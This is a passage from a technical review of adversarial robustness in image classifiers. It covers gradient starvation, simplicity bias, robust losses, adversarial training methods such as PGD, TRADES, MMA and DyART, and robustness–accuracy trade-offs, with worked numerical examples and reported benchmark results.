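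The toy experiments support a causal role for superposition, but in a network trained to minimise reconstruction error, not to classify. The ResNet results only show that robust training changes something related to superposition. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the network has fewer features to store, and less superposition would be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. Gorton and Lewis say they can't measure how much superposition contributes in real models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for fragility, and presents this explanation as a complement to others. In that account, correlations between inputs determine how a network arranges its features. Networks trained on similar data arrange their features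 similarly, so the same perturbations fool them. Feature averaging, in which a network merges the clusters of a class into one unit, is a related way to lose robustness that the features could have had.

### When one feature starves another

None of this explains why a network would neglect a robust feature that predicts the label well. One answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit the data with simple functions and leave more complex features unused. Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on synthetic data. Another answer is gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) studied. Once one feature has made the loss small, the gradient shrinks for all the others, however useful they might be.

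Suppose the input is (1, 0.05) when the label y is +1 and (−1, −0.05) when y is −1. A network's fixed early layers pass on the first coordinate unchanged and multiply the second by 60, so the last layer receives a robust feature r = y and a fragile feature n = 3y. The last layer computes the score w_r·r + w_n·n, with both weights starting at zero. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent on cross-entropy adds 0.1/(1 + e^m) to w_r and three times as much to w_n, where m = w_r + 3w_n is the output margin.

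| Steps | w_r with both features | w_r with the robust feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 9.21 |

The fragile feature supplies nine tenths of the output margin, so the gradient has almost vanished by the time the robust weight reaches 0.7. Longer training doesn't help, because the two weights keep the same ratio. The boundary stays 0.056 from each input, compared with 1 if the classifier used only the robust feature.

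The outcome depends on which feature the network learns first. If the early layers didn't amplify the second coordinate, the same arithmetic would starve the fragile feature and put the boundary as far from the data as possible. Starvation can therefore preserve a network's reliance on fragile features, but it doesn't explain why the network amplifies them. The network may amplify them because they are predictive. Simplicity alone is a doubtful explanation, since in Nakkiran's black and white images the simple rule that the network learned first was the robust one.

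### Spurious features are a different problem

Most research on simplicity bias concerns spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water. A network that relies on the background will fail on a waterbird photographed on land, but turning water into land takes a large change to the image. A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, still predicts the label on new photographs and fails only when somebody perturbs it. A network can have either problem without the other, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

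Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that spurious features can dominate even without cross-entropy's fading gradients. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error on data clusters with perpendicular centres. If the centres have length one and every cluster has variance σ² in each direction, the weight on a cluster that makes up a share π of the data has size π/(σ² + π). For shares of 95% and 5%, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33 when σ² is 0.1, but 0.999 and 0.98 when it is 0.001. The larger cluster therefore keeps more influence after training if the data within clusters vary enough. They also show that the imbalance can persist when a penalty keeps the output margins from growing.

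In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found networks that classify real images, including tissue samples, textiles and terrain, mostly by gradual changes in brightness across the image, although finer detail predicts the class better. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on images with added fog. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the tiny margins there. Fog and blur also differ greatly from the smallest change that fools a network.

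The choice of optimiser also affects simplicity bias. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In one simulation, the negative class is a cluster centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive class is two clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates most of the data, but the most accurate boundary is bent.

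With gradient descent, all the units aligned with the horizontal axis, and the boundary became the vertical line x₁ = 0. With Adam, units with positive outgoing weights settled in two diagonal directions, which bent the boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues prove both outcomes, using sign gradient descent in place of Adam. The gradient for the second coordinate is often much smaller than for the first, but sign updates change both weights by the same amount, so the network still learns to use the second coordinate.

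In the limit of a very wide network, sign updates produce the boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. This boundary is 0.31 from the nearest cluster centre, compared with 0.225 for the vertical line, so the richer features also give a larger input margin here. The proof replaces cross-entropy with a linear loss, whose slope is constant, so the difference comes entirely from how the two algorithms treat gradients of unequal size, not from starvation.

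In experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious features, including Waterbirds, and gave larger margins overall on MNIST digits with a coloured patch. But tiny perturbations can still fool networks trained with Adam. Nakkiran used Adam to train the network on black and white images, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to fool it.

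## How do robust objectives move the boundary?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the loss, the optimiser or the network, but the training loss still depended only on the outputs at the training images. Robust objectives also depend on the outputs near each image. The basic version replaces the loss at each training image with the highest loss at any input within the budget ε of that image. For a linear classifier, this highest loss has an exact formula, which shows how far the objective pushes the boundary.

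### The worst case for a linear classifier

Let m be the output margin of a linear classifier w·x + b on some training input. As the dual norm showed, an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by up to ε‖w‖₁. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the resulting robust loss as

log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)).

The ℓ∞ input margin r equals m/‖w‖₁, so the output margin after the attack is ‖w‖₁·(r − ε). Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies this margin by ten, which lowers the loss if r > ε and raises it if r < ε. On clean data, the same scaling lowers the loss at every correctly classified point, however close it is to the boundary.

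For the same two points at −1 and +1, the linear score a(x − 0.9) has its boundary 0.1 from the point at +1. The table gives the loss at that point for three slopes a. The last column is for a boundary at 0.

| Slope a | Boundary at 0.9, ε = 0 | Boundary at 0.9, ε = 0.05 | Boundary at 0.9, ε = 0.2 | Boundary at 0, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.079 | 5.0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
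| 500 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

With a budget of 0.2, both points can reach a loss near zero only if the boundary lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Until the boundary moves there, a steeper slope makes the loss worse. With a budget of 0.05, the boundary can stay at 0.9, because a steeper slope is enough to bring the loss near zero.

The robust loss therefore gives little reason to move the boundary farther than ε from the training points. At a fixed slope, the loss still falls a little as the boundary moves farther away, but a steeper slope also lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Once every point is more than ε from the boundary, many boundaries can bring the robust loss to zero, and the training algorithm determines which one the classifier learns, as it does on clean data.

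The budget ε can also be too large. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that when ε exceeds the largest attainable margin, the robust loss of a linear classifier has a single finite minimum. Training is then equivalent to clean training with a penalty on the norm of the weights. In the two-point example, no boundary has a margin greater than 1, so with a budget of 1.2 the best slope is zero and the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half everywhere.

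### Adversarial training of networks

A network has no such formula, so training has to search for the worst change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as

minimise over the weights θ: the average of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and δ ranges over all changes within the budget. Each training step has an inner and an outer part. The inner part is a PGD attack, which starts at a random point within the budget of each image in the batch. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The outer part treats the attacked images as ordinary training images and updates the weights once to lower the loss on them. The next batch needs a new attack, because the weights have changed.

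The outer update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth and PGD isn't exact, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

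Robust training updates the weights using only the perturbations that the inner attack finds. Suppose a network gives the point at +1 a score of 5, and the score falls to −1 at 0.9 and rises back to 5 at 0.8. With a budget of 0.2, an attack that takes a single full-length step lands on 0.8, where the loss is 0.0067, so training leaves the error at 0.9 in place. An attack with steps of 0.05 would stop near 0.9, where the loss is 1.3.

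Something similar happens in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a one-step attack and a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to work. To check whether PGD misses much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. For each image, the runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient methods wouldn't find much higher losses nearby, though they acknowledge that it can't rule out isolated points where the loss is much higher.

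The adversarially trained wide residual network for CIFAR-10 reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. Under adversarial training, small networks often failed to learn and predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked.

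The MNIST network also shows that robust training stops rewarding larger margins beyond ε. Its accuracy under attack held for perturbations up to the training budget and dropped sharply just beyond it. The drop isn't always so abrupt. In the CIFAR-10 measurements of Paiton and colleagues, about a third of test images withstood attacks at twice the training budget.

### When the boundary moves the wrong way

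Lowering the loss at an attacked image doesn't always move the boundary away from the original image. Suppose the score along the attack path falls from 2 at the original to 0 at distance 0.1 and −2 at distance 0.2, the attack budget. The loss at the attacked image is 2.13. An update that raises the score there to −1 lowers the loss to 1.31, but if it also makes the score cross zero at distance 0.05, it halves the input margin.

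*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows how the effect of robust training on an input's margin depends on ε. An update that lowers the worst loss within ε of the input increases the distance at which the loss reaches its old worst value. If the margin is larger than ε, the classifier is still right at the worst point, so this distance is a lower bound on the margin, and raising it is useful. If the margin is smaller than ε, the classifier is already wrong there, so the distance is an upper bound, and the margin can shrink even as the bound rises. The update directly increases the margin only when the two are equal. Early in training, almost every margin is smaller than ε, so updates usually raise only the upper bound.

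Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often the boundary moves closer. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an input, and φ the output margin for the input's correct class. The boundary moves away from the input at a speed of

(rate at which training raises φ at x̂) / ‖∇φ(x̂)‖_q,

where the denominator is the slope of φ with respect to the input, in the dual norm. If an update raises φ at the boundary by 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.04 where the slope is 2.5 and by only 0.002 where it is 50. A steep classifier therefore needs a much larger change in its outputs to move its boundary the same distance.

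They applied the formula to a single step of adversarial training on one batch of CIFAR-10 images, using two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. One had received only ordinary training, and the other already classified 42% of images correctly under PGD. Among correctly classified images closer than 8/255 to the boundary, the step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second. Most of these images gained margin, and one step doesn't show whether the others recover later. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images through a full run of adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, and at the end 37.8% of them were still less than 0.05 from the boundary.

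### Separating clean errors from boundary errors

Several later objectives control the boundary more explicitly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that an adversary can succeed on an input for two reasons. Either the classifier already gets the input wrong, or it gets it right but the boundary passes within ε. Counting these cases separately gives

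robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ ranges over the changes of x within the budget. L is again cross-entropy, and in the second term the network's output on the clean image takes the place of the label. The setting 1/λ determines how much the boundary term counts. For two classes with scores s(x) and s(x′), the boundary term is log(1 + exp(−s(x)·s(x′)/λ)), which is large when the two scores have opposite signs.

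The two classifiers from the discussion of cross-entropy, with scores of ±5 at the training points and boundaries at 0 and 0.9, have the same clean loss. But with a budget of 0.2 and λ = 1, the boundary term at +1 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the boundary at 0 and 1.55 for the one at 0.9. The boundary term doesn't depend on the true label, so it pushes the boundary away from every input, including those the network gets wrong, and can be computed on unlabelled images.

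Raising 1/λ gives the boundary term more influence. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A larger network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD and 84.9% on clean images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% and 87.3%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, where fooling its network required an average ℓ2 change 11% larger than fooling the runner-up's. Its advantage over adversarial training was much smaller in later tests with matched networks and stronger attacks.

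### Putting the input margin into the loss

The most direct approach is to write the distance to the boundary into the loss. In 2018, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimated this distance by treating the network as linear around each training input. The estimated distance to the boundary with class j is

d_j = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q,

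and the loss max(0, γ − d_j) penalises any distance below a target γ. They add up this penalty over the rival classes, or take the largest, and usually combine it with cross-entropy. The estimate has the same form as the Lipschitz bound on the input margin, but uses the slope at x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. It is exact for a linear classifier.

In a network, the slope of the score can change just beyond the training input. Suppose the score is 5 at x = 1, falls to 4.95 at x = 0.99, and then drops to 0 at x = 0.9. The slope at the training input is 5, so dividing the score by the slope gives an estimated distance of 1, ten times the true distance of 0.1.

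Elsayed and colleagues also use a shortcut that matters more for the boundary. They treat the denominator as a constant in each update, because differentiating the slope with respect to the weights takes a lot of computation. Each update then raises the output margin, with less weight on examples where the slope is steep, but doesn't directly reduce the slope. On MNIST, they found that this shortcut hardly changed accuracy. On ImageNet, the new loss matched cross-entropy on clean images, at about 78%, and took about 1.6 times as long per training step. Under a one-step attack with perturbations of up to 0.1, accuracy was 44%, compared with 33% for cross-entropy. One-step attacks are weak, and the apparent gain disappeared under stronger attacks in later tests.

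Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training measures the distance with an attack instead. Its objective is

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified examples + β · Σ L(x, y) over misclassified ones,

where d(x) is the input margin, d_max a cap and β a weight. The difficulty is that d(x) comes from a search whose outcome depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that one can still increase it by gradient descent, because lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with that point held fixed, moves the boundary outwards.

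In practice, the method runs PGD on each correctly classified image, searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the predicted class changes, and lowers the cross-entropy loss there. Each image has its own perturbation budget, which grows as the boundary moves away from the image. Training on boundary points alone made the loss around the images so flat that PGD worked poorly, so the objective also includes the loss on the clean images, with a weight of one third.

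With a cap of 3.0, 20.4% of the 500 images were left within 0.05 of the boundary, about half the 37.8% left by a fixed budget of 2.5. Individual budgets also made training easier to tune. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 collapsed to 10.9% clean accuracy. Growing the budget from zero over the first 50 passes gave 58.4%, so a network can learn with this budget if it is reached gradually. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 had 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, almost the same as adversarial training at 8/255. Under attacks of 16/255, MMA training had 18.9% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for adversarial training at 8/255.

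### Giving small margins priority

Xu and colleagues object that MMA training doesn't follow the true gradient of the margin, because it treats the slope factor as a constant. Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), includes this factor. It adds to cross-entropy a cost on each input margin R,

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The resulting update on an example is proportional to

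exp(−αR) · ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q.

It raises the output margin at the nearest boundary point x̂. It gives more weight to examples with small margins and to places where the classifier's output changes slowly with the input, because there the same change in output moves the boundary farther. On CIFAR-10, with α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the exponential is 1 for an image on the boundary and 0.83 for one just inside the cut-off, so the cut-off probably affects which examples get priority more than the exponential does.

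Finding the nearest boundary point across all rival classes would take too long, so DyART replaces the largest rival logit with a smoothed maximum that is never smaller than the true maximum. The resulting boundary lies slightly closer to the data than the real boundary, so pushing it outwards raises a lower bound on the real margin. Training begins with ten epochs of ordinary cross-entropy because the margin loss applies only to correctly classified images.

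In a single step on the ordinarily trained network, DyART reduced the share of images that lost margin from 29.2% to 15.3%, among those closer than 4/255 to the boundary. The gain after full training was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
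| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA training | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

At 8/255, the perturbation size for which every method was tuned, DyART gained 1.5 percentage points over plain adversarial training, and TRADES gained about 1. MMA training fell behind at every perturbation size. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right at 8/255, and plain adversarial training, which trains on points near the boundary, provides nearly all of the improvement. Explicitly measuring the distance to the boundary adds much less.

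### Taking the margin losses apart

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tested which part of DyART matters by adding pieces of it to the linearised loss of Elsayed and colleagues. The pieces were an initial period of ordinary training (a burn-in), the exponential cost, a more accurate search for the boundary point, and the smoothed boundary. They trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They applied the linearised loss only to the input layer and the strongest rival class, and ran DyART without the weight averaging its inventors had used.

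They tested every network against perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack and APGD-CE. APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, an improved version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the version of each network that did best under APGD-CE.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
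| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and strongly weighted exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With accurate boundary search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With accurate search and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The last column shows that the network with 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE got almost every image wrong under AutoAttack, while DyART's accuracy hardly changed. This contradicts Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that burn-in and the exponential cost greatly improve robustness. The simpler losses had mostly made the network harder to attack through its cross-entropy gradients, probably because their updates raise output margins at the training images, and large output margins shrink those gradients.

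Their other conclusion, that DyART owes its success to an accurate gradient of the margin, fits the table better. A more precise distance did not help without an accurate gradient. But no other network in the comparison differs from DyART in the gradient alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. DyART also lost 16 points of clean accuracy here, far more than in the tests by Xu and colleagues with a larger network. Where a method computes its gradient also seems to matter. Adversarial training, TRADES, MMA training and DyART all adjust the network's outputs at changed inputs, whereas the linearised loss adjusts them only at the training inputs.

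### Which robust boundary training selects

Even with a robust loss, many boundaries may satisfy the budget. For linear classifiers on separable data, Li and colleagues identify the one that gradient descent approaches. With an ℓ∞ budget c below the largest attainable ℓ∞ margin, the weights approach the direction of the solution to

minimise ½‖w‖₂², subject to every training example having an output margin of at least 1 + c‖w‖₁.

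Robust training in effect replaces each training point with a cube containing all its allowed perturbations. The budget guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of at least c. Among the boundaries that meet this condition, gradient descent finds the one whose ℓ2 distance from the nearest cube is largest. Li and colleagues call the result a mixed-norm margin, because maximizing it is equivalent to keeping a weighted sum of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the weights small.

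In the earlier example with 1,001 coordinates, the positive point has a first coordinate of 1 and 0.1 everywhere else, and the negative point is its mirror image. Gradient descent on clean data relied on the thousand weak coordinates. With a perturbation budget c, the robust solution gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its size minus c, or zero if c exceeds that size.

| Budget c | Each weak weight, if the first is 1 | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
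|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 3.23 |
| 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 or more, but below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier stops using the weak coordinates completely, but only once the adversary's budget is large enough to reverse them. Training with half that budget hardly improves the ℓ∞ margin. Past the threshold, the margin jumps to 1, ten times what is needed to withstand a budget of 0.1.

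In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study which norm of a linear model's weights should be kept small to resist a given type of perturbation. They show that training on a robust loss can favour a different norm, because of the optimiser or the architecture, and that this mismatch can make the classifier less robust on new data. The row for a budget of 0.05 is a simple example. Among the classifiers that satisfy this budget, a preference for a small ℓ1 norm would select the one with a margin of 1, while gradient descent selects one with a margin of 0.12.

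If the adversary's budget is measured in the ℓ2 norm, it uses the same norm in which the optimiser maximises the margin. Robust training then approaches the same maximum-margin boundary as clean training, but can do so much faster. Suppose the largest attainable margin is 1. Without an adversary, the weights need a norm of 5 to give the nearest points an output margin of 5. With a budget of 0.95, the attack leaves only 0.05 of the distance, so the weights need a norm of 100 for the same output margin. The part of the weights that points in the wrong direction stays bounded in both cases, so it distorts the boundary about twenty times less under robust training.

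Li and colleagues prove that with a suitable budget, the error in direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps, instead of 1/ln T. They confirmed the speed-up on a dataset of four points. However, choosing the budget requires knowing the largest attainable margin almost exactly, because the objective changes once the budget exceeds that margin.

For ℓ∞ budgets, Feng and Paudice show that the logarithmic delay remains. Li and colleagues' proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice's proof allows any constant step size and bounds the error in direction after t steps at order ln ln t / ln t. On one dataset of two points, the error approaches ln ln t / ln t itself, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Longer training therefore improves the boundary slowly here too.

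Large steps can also cause a problem that clean training doesn't have. The term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. If a coordinate is weaker than the budget, its weight should go to zero, but each step overshoots and the weight jumps back and forth across zero. For any number of steps T above a threshold, Feng and Paudice construct a separable dataset on which no constant step size brings the robust loss below a fixed value within T steps. The construction needs 16T⁴ weak coordinates, or 1.6 billion for a hundred steps, so it is a worst case far from any image dataset.

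They also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using squared error and gradient descent on the full dataset, and tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary training this curvature rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training it rose and then drifted downwards. Random perturbations of the images didn't cause this downward drift, so it comes from choosing perturbations that are harmful. Adversarial training also reduces the curvature of the decision boundary, but that is a different quantity, and the experiments don't connect the two.

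### What changes inside the network

A linear classifier can become more robust only by changing its weight on each coordinate, but a network can also change the features its hidden units compute. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training gradually adds a small mixture of many unrelated features to each hidden unit's weights, and that adversarial training removes much of this mixture.

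A unit with 10,000 perpendicular features of length one shows why such a mixture matters. Suppose the unit should detect feature v₁, but has the weights

w = v₁ + 0.05·(v₂ + v₃ + … + v₁₀,₀₀₀).

If an image contains v₁ and five other features at strength 1, the mixture changes the unit's input by at most 0.25, so it does little harm on clean images. But the mixture has a length of about 5, compared with 1 for v₁, so an adversary can cancel the unit's response to v₁ with a change of ℓ2 length 0.2 along −w. This alters each of the other features by only about 0.002. Without the mixture, the adversary would need a change of length 1.

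The robust loss discourages the mixture in the same way it discouraged the weak coordinates. The mixture makes the unit more sensitive to perturbations, which the robust loss penalizes and ordinary cross-entropy does not. An ℓ2 adversary can shift the unit's input by ε‖w‖₂, and the mixture raises ‖w‖₂ from 1 to 5.1 while contributing little on clean images.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, on artificial inputs that combine a few features at a time with noise. Small perturbations can fool the network after training on clean data, but after adversarial training, even with a simple one-step attack, it withstands every perturbation of the same size. They also prove that linear classifiers and other simple models can't be robust on these data, whatever the training algorithm, so a network needs its hidden units to be robust here.

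Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the purification account. It also fits the results of Gorton and Lewis, who found that adversarial training roughly halved the interference between features in toy networks. In this account, robust training keeps the useful features and removes contamination from the weights that detect them, whereas in the account of Ilyas and colleagues it discards fragile features that predict the label. A network could do both, but the effects on clean accuracy would differ. Discarding a predictive feature loses information about the label, while removing contamination that contributes almost nothing on clean images should reduce accuracy very little.

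## Why can moving the boundary cost clean accuracy?

Robustly trained networks usually label fewer unmodified images correctly than ordinarily trained networks do. In some explanations, this loss comes from the data itself, so no training method could avoid it. In others, it comes from too few training examples or too simple a model, so a larger training set or network should remove it.

### Features that are accurate but fragile

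In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features are weak. Each is Gaussian, with variance 1 and a small mean in the direction of y. Suppose there are 100 weak features with mean 0.2·y. The sign of each one matches y only 58% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time.

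An adversary who can change each feature by 0.4 moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.2·y to −0.2·y. The sign of their average then matches the label only 2.3% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 cannot reverse its sign. The best classifier for clean data scores each example by the log-odds of the label, which equal 2.94 times the first feature plus 0.4 times the sum of the weak ones.

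| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for clean data | 99.2% | 5.7% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this choice. After the attack, positive examples whose first feature is +1 have the same distribution as unattacked negative examples whose first feature is +1. Any classifier therefore predicts +1 equally often in both groups, which is correct for the first group and wrong for the second. The first group contains 95% of the positive examples and the second only 5% of the negative ones, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

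Gaussian features with different amounts of noise produce the same conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses a formula for the most robust classifier of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Against an ℓ2 adversary, the best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. This is equivalent to adding variance τ in every direction, which lowers the weight on weak but nearly noise-free features.

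In the earlier example with class means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.02, the best classifier for clean data gave the second coordinate about sixty times the weight of the first. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, τ is about 0.05, and the robust classifier gives the second coordinate only 0.57 times the weight of the first. Robust accuracy rises from under 0.01% to 95.1%, but clean accuracy falls from over 99.9999% to 98.3%. Kumano proves that this kind of drop in clean accuracy persists even with unlimited data. It disappears if the noise is equally strong in all directions, because adding τ rescales all the weights equally and leaves the boundary in place.

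This account applies to photographs only if their fragile features carry information about the label that their robust features lack. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues doubt that they do. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features of a typical positive example favour +1 by odds of about 3,000 to 1, and the attack makes them favour −1 by the same odds. But an imperceptible change to a photograph doesn't alter what people see in it, and in standard datasets, images of different classes lie more than twice the attack budget apart. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, since people can classify these images accurately despite such changes.

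Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on brittle features for their accuracy, and robust training would remove those features. This second reply drops the claim that the data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable, and assumes only that training fails to find the better classifier.

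Their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST resemble the model. An ordinary classifier gave weight even to features that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one gave none to features below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust. These results show a trade-off only among linear classifiers.

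### Too few training examples

Robust learning can need more examples even when the same classifier is best for both clean and robust accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two Gaussian classes with the same amount of noise in every coordinate. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean equal to the label y (±1) and a standard deviation of 6. Giving every coordinate the same weight is then best both with and without an ℓ∞ adversary. The learner doesn't know this, so it multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights. The approximate results are as follows.

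| Training examples | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget 0.25 | ℓ∞ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 97% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With one training example, most of each weight is noise. The errors in 10,000 weights mostly cancel out on clean inputs, but they all add to the sum of the absolute weights, which increases the shift that an ℓ∞ adversary can cause. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise.

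Schmidt and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends beyond averaging. In their d-dimensional setting, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, while a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy at a budget ε of up to 1/4. With fewer than roughly ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. Kumano finds a similar gap for transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. To come equally close to the best possible error, they need one example for ordinary prediction and a number proportional to √d for robust prediction.

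How many more examples robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on the data. If every coordinate is +1 or −1, much like pixels that are nearly black or white, learning a robust linear classifier still takes many more examples. But learning a robust classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign takes no more than ordinary learning. Adding such a thresholding step on MNIST greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

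These results explain why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues address the second question by showing how correctly labelled extra examples can make a predictor worse on clean inputs. They study linear regression in which the learner picks the smallest weights that fit all the training data.

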